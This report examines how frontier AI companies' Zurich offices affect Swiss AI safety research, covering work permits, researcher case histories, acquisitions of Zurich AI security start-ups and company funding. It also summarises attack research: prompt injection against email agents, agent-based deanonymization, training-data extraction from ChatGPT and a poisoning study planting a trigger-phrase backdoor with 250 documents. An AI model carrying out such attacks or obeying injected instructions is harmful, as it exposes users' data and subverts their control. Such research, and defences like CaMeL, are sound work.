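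An employer normally has to show that it could not find a suitable person in Switzerland, the EU or EFTA before it hires someone from a third country. In practice, according to viktor-shcherb's personal blog post *Path to working permits for Swiss graduates*, the employer has to advertise the job for about three weeks, explain why it rejected each local applicant and compare the salary with Swiss norms. The permit also counts towards an annual quota, which the Swiss government set at 8,500 people for 2026, with 4,500 residence permits and 4,000 short-stay permits (Federal Council, 2025).

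Since parliament changed the law in 2011, third-country graduates of Swiss universities have been able to stay for six months to look for a job, and employers have not had to put local candidates first if the work is of high scientific or economic interest. Six months is enough for most, since the PhDs in EPFL's survey who found work in Switzerland took about 15 weeks on average. But graduates still need a place in the quota, according to *Reducing barriers to global talent* by the think tank Avenir Suisse, which puts the number of third-country graduates at about 4,000 a year.

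The scientific interest condition favours research laboratories. Mondaq's *Employment of university graduates from third countries with a Swiss degree* argues that the term should be read broadly and says that it usually covers scientific work in research and development. A job designing model architectures at Anthropic should qualify easily, while one writing policy briefs for a small non-profit would probably need more justification.

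People disagree about how much the quota matters. The business federation economiesuisse argues that permits are so scarce that companies won't use one on an inexperienced graduate. It puts the cost of training third-country nationals at about CHF 180 million a year, and says that neither the economy nor the state benefits if they cannot work in Switzerland afterwards. But the law firm VISCHER writes in *Quotas for foreigners in Switzerland in 2026* that the quota has not been a significant obstacle in recent years, because there were more permits than applications. VISCHER has the better evidence on the quota itself, though some companies may not bother to apply, and the number of unused permits would not show how many.

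A large employer can deal with all this more easily than a small one because it has lawyers, pays well above Swiss norms, and can place someone in London while an application is pending. Viktor-shcherb's list of exemptions from the local-candidate rule also includes transfers within a company group, which a start-up with one office can't use. Yet even Anthropic warns applicants in Zurich that it cannot get a visa for everyone.

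The advantage is over small companies and self-employment, not ETH, since Ory notes that permits are considerably harder to obtain in industry than in universities. Even so, 27 of the 52 third-country PhDs in EPFL's survey stayed in Switzerland, 20 of them in industry, and only 5 of the 25 who left blamed permits. Other foreign PhDs stayed somewhat more often (47 of 74, or 64%, compared with 52%), but the groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

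A permit refusal can still change the course of a graduate's career. Swissinfo's *Non-EU graduates struggle with Swiss job access*, an older article, describes an ETH computer science graduate who lost a job at a Swiss company because the authorities rejected his permit, and then went to Germany. One PhD graduate in EPFL's survey gave up a plan to become self-employed for similar reasons. If permit rules push foreign graduates to join established companies instead of founding their own, the large offices gain staff at the expense of the Swiss start-ups that critics want.

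The government has since made the rules for founders more flexible. According to SME Portal's *Facilitating admission to the labor market for foreign nationals*, officials can now consider company shares when judging whether a start-up pays enough, and cantons have more freedom to extend a founder's permit after two years.

Parliament has been more cautious about employees. In December 2023 it sent back a bill to ease admission for foreigners with Swiss degrees, and the federal government responded with a narrower plan. In May 2026 the Federal Council adopted a proposal to give third-country nationals up to six months to find a job after postdoctoral work in Switzerland, according to the EU asylum agency's *Federal Council adopts proposal to amend the Foreign Nationals and Integration Act* (2026). This would help someone who earned her doctorate in India and then came to ETH as a postdoc,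 since she has no Swiss degree. It would make her easier to hire for both frontier AI companies and Swiss public bodies.

### How one count could mean a loss or a gain

If ETH and EPFL graduates join the frontier companies' Zurich offices, Swiss research and government could lose or gain people, depending on what the graduates would have done otherwise and how many later leave the companies for a Swiss university, public body or non-profit.

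The table shows where everyone is five years later under three assumptions about the first question and two about the second. All 100 remain in Switzerland. To keep the sums simple, we assume that nobody who would have gone abroad or to another Swiss employer would later have moved into Swiss research or government.

| Without the offices | Swiss universities, public bodies and non-profits | Elsewhere in Switzerland | Abroad | Gain in Swiss residents | Change in universities, public bodies and non-profits if 20 later join them | Same, if 5 later join them |
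|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half would have stayed in research or government | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 | −30 | −45 |
| same pattern as EPFL's PhDs of 2022 | 16 | 46 | 38 | +38 | +4 | −11 |
| three quarters would have gone abroad | 5 | 20 | 75 | +75 | +15 | 0 |

Switzerland gains residents in every row of the table, so the offices look good in migration figures. But the same 100 hires can leave universities and public bodies with 45 fewer people or 15 more.

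The middle row uses real data, and its result is close to zero. Of the 151 PhDs in EPFL's survey, 24 (about 16 in 100) worked in the Swiss public or non-profit sector, and 58 lived abroad. That sector would break even if 16 of the 100 company researchers eventually moved into it, gain four people if 20 did, and lose eleven if only five did.

EPFL's averages may be wrong for the people whom AI companies hire. The loss could be larger, because someone with a strong publication record is more likely than the average PhD graduate to stay in research. It could also be smaller, because many of the 16 were probably postdocs on temporary contracts who would have moved on within five years anyway. The assumption that 20 later leave for research or government is also fairly generous, since the upper limit for returns in Akcigit and colleagues' American data was about 30%.

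The sums count people rather than knowledge of AI safety. If ten of the 100 had been safety specialists, and only two of the 20 who later left the companies had safety experience, Swiss institutions could have gained staff overall while losing most of their safety expertise.

EPFL could collect much of the missing information with small changes to its questionnaire. It already asks how many job offers each graduate received, and the PhDs working in Switzerland had 1.6 on average. If it also asked graduates to name the best offer they turned down, and surveyed them again after five years, it would have evidence on both assumptions in the table.

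## Case histories of Swiss safety groups and companies

An ETH group that studies attacks on AI models has grown from one professor in 2022 to about nine people. Only one of its members has publicly announced a move to a frontier AI company. Two of three Zurich companies that protect or test AI systems now have foreign owners, but both buyers were security firms, not frontier AI companies.

The main cases here are groups in Switzerland whose published work is mostly about AI safety or security. They were chosen regardless of what became of their people, because examples of both brain drain and thriving start-ups are easy to find in Zurich. One ETH group and three Zurich companies fit this criterion. An EPFL group fits it less well, and a few other careers serve only as comparisons. The list is not complete, because Switzerland has other groups in the field.

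### An ETH group that kept growing

Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor of computer science, leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH. The lab designs attacks on machine-learning systems to find out how badly they can fail, and uses the results to make them safer. One of its subjects is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An agent summarising someone's emails might, for example, follow an instruction in one of them to forward the rest to a stranger. In May 2025 the lab's AgentDojo, which measures how well agents resist such attacks, won first prize in SafeBench, a competition for safety tests.

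*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the person behind an anonymous online account. Four of the six authors, including Tramèr, were at ETH. Another worked at Anthropic, and Lermen was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The researchers studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities could be checked. An AI model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so nine in ten of its guesses were right. In nearly all the remaining cases it made no guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

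People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so the share would presumably be lower among people who are. Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists they tested, though the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

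These experiments cost less than $2,000 in total. A university group that could never afford to train an AI model can therefore still find a serious safety problem with models that anyone can pay to use. The ETH researchers were also free to expose a weakness in Anthropic's own data, with help from an Anthropic employee.

Tramèr joined ETH in 2022, and by about May 2025 the group's website listed at least five doctoral students. In early 2026, his CV listed a postdoc and eight doctoral students, one of whom had gone to Anthropic. It also listed eight conference papers for 2022, 11 for 2023, 14 for 2024 and 13 for 2025. Researchers elsewhere led many of these papers, and most describe work from the year before, so they are only a rough guide to the group's health. But neither the staff list nor the papers suggest that the newer offices have emptied the group.

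Tramèr's group might have grown faster without the company offices. He won six grants in 2024 from funders such as Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and this money could have hidden some crowding out. If a strong applicant chose a job at Google over a doctorate with Tramèr, the group would have hired someone else, and its staff list would not show the loss.

### Two doctoral students and their next jobs

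Javier Rando, the student who went to Anthropic, describes himself on his website as a safety researcher there who is still finishing his doctorate. He works on new threats to language models, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. He had published on the same subject at ETH. He has stayed in safety research, but his work is no longer independent.

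Rando's website does not list the city where he works. If he is in San Francisco or London, where Anthropic advertises most of its safety jobs, its Zurich office probably played no part in his leaving ETH. If he is in Zurich, the office may have kept him in Switzerland, since he took his first degree in Barcelona and could have found work in many countries. He spent the summer of 2024 on a safety team at Meta, before Anthropic announced a Zurich office, so he was already open to working for a company. ETH lost him because of the office only if he would have refused the same job abroad and stayed on as a postdoc.

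Edoardo Debenedetti, AgentDojo's first author, is also finishing his doctorate. According to his website, he has become a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company, a start-up. He still works on prompt injection.

As a master's student at EPFL, he did an internship at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the federal defence department, and later won one of its doctoral fellowships, according to EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS*. The federal government found a future AI security specialist early and helped pay for his training, but he then took a job in the private sector. No frontier company hired him, so closing the Zurich offices would not have kept him in public research.

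Two moves to companies in about four years is roughly what one would expect. If the group averaged five members, it would have had 1.3 such moves at the American rate for researchers under 40 (6.6% a year). The comparison is crude because doctoral students have to leave eventually, while many of the American researchers had permanent posts. Tramèr's first students are only now finishing, so the next two or three years will be a better test. The two departures would leave him with seven researchers if no one replaces them.

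### Leaving Switzerland for another university

EPFL's case history mostly follows Maksym Andriushchenko, who earned his doctorate there in 2024 under Nicolas Flammarion. Flammarion's group studies machine learning theory and robustness. The two helped create RobustBench, which compares how well image-recognition models withstand images altered to fool them. They later worked with Tramèr's group on JailbreakBench, a set of tests for attacks that bypass a language model's rules.

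Andriushchenko stayed at EPFL for a time as a postdoc, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research centre where he now leads the AI safety and alignment group. According to the MATS page *Maksym Andriushchenko*, he is also in charge of a chapter of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment written for governments.

After leaving Switzerland, Andriushchenko set up the AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen, which lists six doctoral students, five interns and four students writing master's theses. Had he set it up in Lausanne, it would have been one of the larger safety groups in Switzerland.

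No Zurich office seems to have played a part. He had already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, so he could probably have joined a company. He instead accepted an opportunity to run his own group, which few people get within a year or two of a doctorate. EPFL or ETH would have needed to offer a similar post to keep him, and it is unclear whether either tried.

His career is a biased example because researchers who lead safety groups are much easier to find than those who went to work for a bank. Among the less prominent students he supervised in Switzerland, Hao Zhao wrote a master's thesis at EPFL and stayed there for a doctorate, and Joshua Freeman did a master's project at ETH and then became a software engineering intern at Meta.

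Evžen Wybitul left Switzerland even earlier in his career. He came to ETH from Prague to study data science and turned to AI safety there. He then went through the MATS programme in Berkeley twice, with mentors from Google DeepMind, and is now doing a doctorate on AI safety and governance at Oxford, according to Bakala Foundation's *Evžen Wybitul*. He did not belong to any of the groups selected here, but he is an example of a student who left Switzerland for safety research without a company hiring him. More doctoral places in AI safety at ETH might have kept him.

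### Three Zurich companies, two of them sold

Lakera is the Zurich safety company with the clearest link to big technology firms. AI specialists from Google and Meta founded it in 2021, according to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*. Its two main products are Lakera Red, which looks for weaknesses in an AI system before a customer deploys it, and Lakera Guard, which checks the running system and tries to block attacks such as prompt injection.

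In September 2025 the Israeli security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. The companies did not disclose the price, which Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* put at an estimated $300 million. Check Point planned to make Zurich its global centre for AI security research (Harme, 2025, *Check Point acquires Lakera to create AI security centre in Zurich*). Buyers often make such promises when they announce a deal, and it is too early to tell whether Check Point will keep this one. If it does, Switzerland will keep the jobs, and the main change will be that managers in Tel Aviv set the team's priorities.

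The founders' experience at Google and Meta could be an example of the spillover that defenders of the offices describe. Check Point also mentions the team's background at both companies and in the aerospace industry. But Google employs AI specialists in many cities, and it is unclear how many of the founders worked for it in Zurich. Only those who did would be evidence of spillover from the Zurich office.

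Invariant Labs came out of ETH in 2024 and was independent for a much shorter time. Its tools let software developers monitor, check and restrict what AI agents do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Tramèr co-founded the company. Its chief executive, Marc Fischer, had worked with him and Debenedetti on AgentDojo, so the company grew directly out of academic safety research.

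CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition* reported that Snyk, an American security company, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025 for an undisclosed price and used it to set up a new research arm. In a statement published by Data Centre Solutions, Fischer said that agents need closer oversight than ordinary software and that Snyk shared this view, though he had reason to praise Snyk because he had just sold it his company. Snyk does seem to have bought Invariant Labs for its research, because the company was only about a year old.

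The third company, LatticeFlow AI, has not been for sale and has itself bought a competitor's technology.

In January 2026 LatticeFlow AI took over AI Sonar, a Dublin business. AI Sonar finds the AI systems that an organisation is using, while LatticeFlow AI tests them, so "competitor" is perhaps too strong a word for AI Sonar. LatticeFlow AI's announcement (2026) lists research offices in Zurich, Sofia and Dublin.

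LatticeFlow AI says its four founders, Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik and the professors Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause, all came from ETH. They began with software that finds errors in image-recognition models and their data. Later, with ETH and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, the company developed COMPL-AI, which turns the European Union's AI law into technical tests for language models. A public body that had to check a model against that law would need something similar. In September 2026 the company was still publishing tests under its own name. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) describes one of them, a test for political bias.

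Krause told the NZZ that a large share of ETH AI Center graduates join big technology companies. He is also a co-founder and scientific adviser of LatticeFlow AI, so he has a stake in a company that probably wants to hire some of those graduates. His observation may still be right, but his stake is another reason to want a count of how many graduates join big technology companies.

Research at all three companies still meets the definition of independence used so far, because neither they nor their acquirers depend on selling AI models for their income. But this definition is easy to meet. Check Point and Snyk can decide which findings to publish, and a security company has little reason to spend money on a risk that no customer will pay to avoid.

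### Too little capital at home

Raphael Tobler, president of the Swiss Startup Association, says a lack of Swiss capital and appetite for risk drives some AI companies to Silicon Valley. ICTjournal reports that he told the NZZ that AI companies need large investments. A shortage of capital would be a problem even if Google had never come to Zurich. Tobler speaks for start-ups, which would benefit from more investment, but the histories of these companies partly support him.

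Lakera raised $20 million in July 2024, bringing its total to $30 million (Fortune, 2024). Atomico, a London firm, led the round, and Redalpine, from Zurich, also took part. LatticeFlow AI raised $12 million in 2022, for a total of $14.8 million, in a round led by Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean (FF News). Both start-ups had to look abroad for their lead investors.

The sums are small next to what frontier companies spend on staff. Lakera's $30 million, worth about CHF 26 million at the time, would have paid 30 researchers Anthropic's lowest advertised Zurich salary for about three years, with nothing left for computing, rent or sales. A Swiss start-up in this position can look for more money abroad, sell itself or stay small.

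None of the three companies moved to Silicon Valley, though Lakera had an office in San Francisco. Calcalist names three other security companies that bought AI security start-ups at around the same time, so Check Point may simply have offered a good price in a busy market. Lakera's sale to a foreign buyer therefore does not prove that Swiss capital was lacking.

A sale can also give founders the means to start another company. Vechev co-founded DeepCode, which used AI to find faults in software, and Snyk bought it in 2020. He and Tsankov also co-founded ChainSecurity, which the accounting firm PwC took over that year, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise. Two other DeepCode founders worked for Snyk for a while and then started LogicStar AI with Vechev and ETH researcher Mark Niklas Müller, INSAIT reported.

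LogicStar AI builds agents that maintain software on their own, which is capabilities work. Switzerland got its entrepreneurs back, but AI safety gained little. According to INSAIT, the former DeepCode product brings Snyk more than $100 million a year. Some of Vechev's other former students have stayed close to ETH. His research group, the SRI Lab, lists Max Baader as a postdoc there and Benjamin Bichsel as head of the start-up NetFabric.

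### From Google's Zurich office to an ETH chair

Tramèr moved from a company office to a public university, the move that critics of the offices would most like to see. After two degrees at EPFL and a doctorate at Stanford, he worked at Google Brain in Zurich from 2021 to 2022. He then became a professor at nearby ETH, where he now trains safety researchers.

Google may deserve only modest credit for this. Tramèr's title there was visiting faculty, which suggests that he came as a guest from academia and may already have had the ETH job. He had also studied in Switzerland, so he had other reasons to return from California. The clearer benefit is his lasting contact with Andreas Terzis, his host at Google, who later worked with him and Debenedetti on a defence that limits the damage from prompt injection by tracking where an agent's data comes from.

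None of the people in these histories went from a frontier company's Zurich office to the federal administration or a Swiss non-profit. Such a move would be less visible than a professorship, since civil servants rarely have websites listing their publications. But Google has been in Zurich for more than twenty years, and if its former staff often went on to advise the government about AI, some would probably be well known by now.

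Losing professors to companies would do more damage than losing students, because professors take their teaching with them. At its July 2026 meeting, the ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, noted one departure from ETH, a political scientist leaving for Hannover. It also promoted two ETH computer scientists, Ana Klimovic and Siyu Tang, according to its *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026). Tang works on computer vision, a field in which the companies' Zurich offices are especially strong, so ETH can still keep at least some of the people the companies might want. However, one meeting is a very small sample, and a professor who cut her hours to work part-time for a company might not appear in such an announcement.

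### Why the cases give no rate

The frontier companies' Zurich offices explain surprisingly little of what happened in these cases.

| Case | Outcome | Likely effect of a frontier company's Zurich office |
|---|---|---|
| Rando | Anthropic | unclear; depends on where he works and what he would have accepted |
| Debenedetti | AI security start-up | none apparent |
| Andriushchenko | leads a safety group in Germany | none apparent |
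| Wybitul | doctorate at Oxford | none apparent |
| Tramèr | from Google Brain to ETH | useful contacts; he might have returned anyway |
| Lakera | sold to Check Point | possibly helped, if founders came from Google in Zurich |
| Invariant Labs | sold to Snyk | none apparent |
| LatticeFlow AI | still independent | none apparent |

Several outcomes depended on whether someone offered a research post or an investment. This fits Tobler's argument about companies, and something similar may apply to universities. Andriushchenko and Wybitul both found places abroad to do the work they wanted.

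The table's cases are too few and overlap too much to support a percentage. Only two of Tramèr's doctoral students have publicly known next jobs, one of them at a frontier company, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the share who join frontier companies runs from about 1% to 99%. Tramèr and Debenedetti worked on AgentDojo with the head of Invariant Labs, and Vechev helped to found both LatticeFlow AI and DeepCode, so a handful of ETH professors account for most of the table.

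The losses that critics fear most are the hardest to find this way. A list of former members wouldn't include a master's student who might have joined Tramèr's group but went straight to Google, and there would be no acquisition announcement for a safety start-up that closed because it couldn't hire anyone.

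## Donations, fellowships, internships and joint papers: what the companies give local researchers

Google gave the ETH AI Center CHF 500,000 in 2026, enough to pay two doctoral students for about three years. It seems to be the only recent gift of publicly known size from a frontier AI company to Swiss AI research. Taxpayers and foundations give Swiss universities far more. ETH and EPFL would find it harder to replace the time company researchers spend on joint work than the donations.

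### Google: a gift, three doctoral students and a student club

The figure for Google's gift comes from the NZZ, as cited by ICTjournal, and any conditions on the gift are not public. The ETH AI Center doesn't appear to publish its total budget, so the best comparison is with its fellowship salaries. If the centre still had the 17 doctoral students and eight postdocs it had in 2021, and paid them all at its current first-year rates, their salaries would total about CHF 2 million a year. Google's gift would cover a quarter of that for one year, or less than two years' pay for one researcher on the lowest salary Anthropic advertised in Zurich.

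Other donors give much more. ETH received over CHF 685 million in donations in 2025, according to ETH Zurich Foundation's *More support than ever* (2026). The total was unusually high, partly because of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German entrepreneur's charity, which is paying for about 20 professorships over 30 years in Zurich and Heilbronn, Germany. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Make an impact, shape the future* thanks Google, Meta, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and two other foundations for donations that made the AI Center possible in 2020. If Google stopped giving, the centre would probably lose a few fellowships but continue operating.

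In 2025, Google also gave three ETH doctoral students scholarships and mentoring from its own researchers. The amount is not public, but three full salaries at the centre's rates would cost at least CHF 219,000 a year. Mentors can tell students which problems matter in practice, and Google gets to know three possible recruits before they graduate.

Recruitment is more obviously the aim at GDG on Campus Zurich, a student club in the worldwide network of Google Developer Groups. Netzwoche, citing the NZZ, reported that Google uses the club's hackathons and meetings to recruit students. There are no figures on how many members Google has hired.

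Google is also an industry member of the Swiss National AI Institute, which the ETH and EPFL AI centres run together. EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* lists the work the partnership supports, including human-AI interaction, climate applications and the evaluation of generative models. Evaluation could include safety testing, but the centre gives no amounts or project names. According to Swiss AI Initiative's *Industry Partnerships*, members receive publicity, a single contact for both universities and "AI Talent & Innovation opportunities". The institute therefore offers to help companies meet students, though its leaders worry about those students leaving.

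Google's larger research programmes do little for safety research in Switzerland. Its charitable arm gave EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center a share of a $20 million science fund, for work on data from nuclear fusion experiments. trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Google offered 200 European researchers its scientific tools, such as the protein model AlphaFold 3. The European Commission will choose the researchers from an EU programme, and it is unclear whether those in Switzerland can take part. Even if they can, safety researchers would have more use for privileged access to Gemini than for these tools.

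### Microsoft: joint projects that had to fit the company's priorities

Microsoft has worked with ETH and EPFL since 2008, and the terms of their joint programme are much better documented than those of Google's gifts. Microsoft promised CHF 5 million over five years, according to ETH Zurich (2014). Microsoft (2018) counts 17 projects supported in that period, or about CHF 290,000 each if all the money went to projects.

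In a later call for proposals, the *Swiss Joint Research Center RFP*, Microsoft offered to fund up to ten projects. It would pay the salary and overheads of one doctoral student per project for two years. A doctorate normally takes longer, so the universities had to find the rest of the money.

Every project needed an active collaborator at Microsoft, and "strategic alignment with Microsoft" was one of the selection criteria. A committee chose the winners, and in 2018 three of its five members came from Microsoft and two from the universities. Researchers had to give Microsoft each paper before publication. The company could not veto an accurate paper, but it could require researchers to delete its confidential information or to wait while it applied for a patent.

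These projects were only partly independent. The professors proposed the topics, led the work and kept most of their freedom to publish, but Microsoft had a large say in which topics received money.

Microsoft's *Swiss Joint Research Center* lists 16 projects for 2022–2023, on subjects from protein design to robots that people steer through a headset. Six were about computer security, such as protecting a bank's data from the cloud company that stores it. None tested whether a language model was dangerous, although many of the projects began before ChatGPT made this question urgent.

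An earlier project was closer to AI safety. Between 2019 and 2021, Microsoft supported David Lindner, a doctoral student of Andreas Krause. Lindner studied how an AI system can learn what people want by asking them for feedback when nobody can write the goal down exactly. The difficulty is to learn as much as possible from few questions. Lindner later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety.

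The programme may have ended. Microsoft guaranteed its funding only until 2023, and the newest projects on its list date from that round. Microsoft's newer Zurich team belongs to a different division, and there is no sign that it has taken over the funding.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: model credits and a lecture

ETH Zurich Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia among ETH's corporate donors, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Either company could still have donated anonymously, as some donors do.

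Both companies have programmes for outside researchers, which people in Switzerland can use without help from a Zurich office. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credit for using its models, and Anthropic has given free credit for safety research. Small sums can still be useful, as the cheap experiments on anonymous accounts showed. But credit usually buys only the access any paying customer gets, which doesn't include inspecting a model's internal workings or training data, or testing the model before its release.

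OpenAI has also offered larger grants. In December 2023 it announced a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The programme included one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half for living costs and half for computing. Five months after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the safety team behind it. A Swiss group that depended on such grants could lose its income because of a reorganisation in California.

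Anthropic's clearest link with ETH is a public lecture. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, is due to speak there on 10 December 2026 with the computer scientist Ana Klimovic, according to ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026). They will discuss topics including AI safety and the role of universities in frontier research. The lecture may lead to joint projects, and it will put Anthropic in front of several hundred possible applicants.

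### Professors and students with two employers

Marc Pollefeys, the ETH professor who led Microsoft's older laboratory in Zurich, is the best-known local example of dual affiliation. He was one of Microsoft's named partners in at least seven of the joint projects with ETH and EPFL, most of them about computer vision or robotics. He therefore acted for the company in projects that it funded for his colleagues.

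This arrangement has advantages. Pollefeys knew both institutions, and younger professors benefited from the programme. One of his projects paid for a doctoral student of Siyu Tang, whom ETH promoted in 2026. But the arrangement also gave colleagues a reason to propose work that suited his laboratory at Microsoft, which could have influenced what they studied without compromising their results.

American technology companies in Zurich also offer internships to ETH researchers, but nobody has published how many. Student interns can work on systems too expensive for a university and use the experience in their theses, while the company learns whether it wants to hire them.

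| Support | Amount | Period | Known conditions or benefits to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's gift to the ETH AI Center | CHF 500,000 | 2026 | not public |
| Google's support for three ETH doctoral students | not public | 2025 | Google researchers act as mentors |
| Google's membership of the Swiss National AI Institute | not public | current | contact with students, publicity |
| Microsoft's programme with ETH and EPFL | CHF 1 million a year from 2014 | 2008 to at least 2023 | Microsoft partner in each project, fit with company priorities, early sight of papers |
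| OpenAI's credit for researchers | up to $1,000 each | no end date known | researchers must apply |
| Internships | not public | current | a trial period before hiring |

### Three joint papers on AI security

Joint papers are the strongest evidence that company contact helps Swiss safety research. In one, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), researchers at ETH, Google and Google DeepMind described CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection.

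Suppose a user asks an AI agent to send meeting minutes to the address in Anna's latest email, where an attacker has hidden instructions. An ordinary agent would read the request and the email together, but CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the email and extracts the address, but cannot send anything. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before any risky step. It can refuse to send the minutes to an address the rules do not allow, whatever instructions the email contains.

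The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the ETH group's set of tasks and attacks. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee against the attacks its rules cover, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That is a small loss of usefulness for a defence that doesn't depend on a model detecting every attack. However, somebody has to write the rules, and an attacker can still make the agent summarise an email wrongly.

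Google probably contributed mainly expertise. Its co-authors included engineers who protect large software systems for a living, and CaMeL applies methods from that field to AI agents. ETH had a good test and experience in attacking AI models. Neither side needed non-public access to a model, so a university with the right security engineers could have done the same work.

In a second project, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes produced passages from its training data instead, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages with $200 of queries.

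OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers had to check the passages against about nine terabytes of internet text. The two lead authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Florian Tramèr was at ETH. Google contributed skilled researchers to a paper that embarrassed a competitor, and might have been less eager to publish the same finding about Gemini.

Computing power mattered more in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study, and Javier Rando was the link to ETH. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and planted harmful documents in the training text. In this experiment, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The number of documents needed hardly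 changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard to do with a large model. The study does not settle whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant, or whether the result holds for much larger models.

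These papers are a biased sample of joint projects, because a project that a company stopped would leave no paper. Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its internal review of publications, and an ETH co-author cannot easily publish a joint paper without the company's agreement.

### Does company money steer or silence researchers?

Many academics in AI have financial ties to technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of 135 professors working on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies at some point in their careers. Among 33 professors who worked on the ethics of AI, 32 had some financial tie, counting past jobs and internships.

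This shows how common the ties are, but not what effect they have. The paper counted a student fellowship from 20 years ago the same as a large current grant, and it didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The share with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–2009 to 55% in 2018–2019. Only 1% of the papers discussed possible harm from the work. Companies may have encouraged the papers' narrow focus on performance, but academics could have chosen it themselves, and the field has paid much more attention to safety since then.

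Medicine offers better evidence that sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined many comparisons of drug and medical device studies and found that company-sponsored studies were 34% more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the product. The closest parallel in AI would be a university group that takes money from a company to test that company's model. None of the Swiss support described here clearly fits that case.

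ETH can reply that the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching, and that its own rules on donations leave decisions about research and appointments to the university. These rules are a sensible protection against a donor who wants to suppress a finding, but they do less about one who only pays for certain subjects. If Google offers money for climate models and nobody offers any for testing Gemini, ETH can follow its rules and still end up with more climate research. The ETH Foundation publishes donors' names without the size of each gift, which makes such a pattern hard for outsiders to see.

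There is little sign so far that company money has silenced anyone in Switzerland. Krause publicly criticised the flow of graduates to American technology companies in the same year that Google gave his centre CHF 500,000, and ETH researchers exposed a weakness in Anthropic's data. But neither case is a hard test, because criticism of recruitment does a company less harm than proof that its main product is dangerous. Company influence on the choice of research topics is better documented, since Microsoft openly selected projects partly for their relevance to its own research.

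Safety researchers can also turn to charities. ETH's donors in 2025 included Good Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, all of which have funded work on AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the billionaires behind Good Ventures and Schmidt Sciences, were both early investors in Anthropic, so even this money is not completely separate from the companies.

### Alps and Apertus: research without a company

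The main public alternative is the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH and EPFL started in December 2023. The ETH Board gave it CHF 20 million for 2025–2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That averages CHF 5 million a year, ten times the size of Google's gift.

The Swiss AI Initiative's computing power is worth even more. The initiative uses Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips (GPUs). It planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2025, according to its *Call for Large Grants* from that spring. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. At an assumed commercial price of $2 per GPU hour, this computing would cost $20 million to $40 million.

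This is enough for some experiments that might seem to require a company. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The largest models in the poisoning study had 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens, so each took about 2 × 10²² operations. If a chip on Alps manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one such model needs about 14,000 GPU hours. All 72 models, most of them much smaller, would need roughly 170,000. The initiative expected a typical large project to ask for more than 500,000. A Swiss group could therefore have run this study on public computers, if it had the people to do it.

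The initiative also built Apertus, a family of language models whose training data and code are open. CSCS, the supercomputing centre that runs Alps, announced version 1.5 in July 2026 and gave Swiss academics direct access to it (CSCS, 2026). The new version can process images and sound and is better at using other software.

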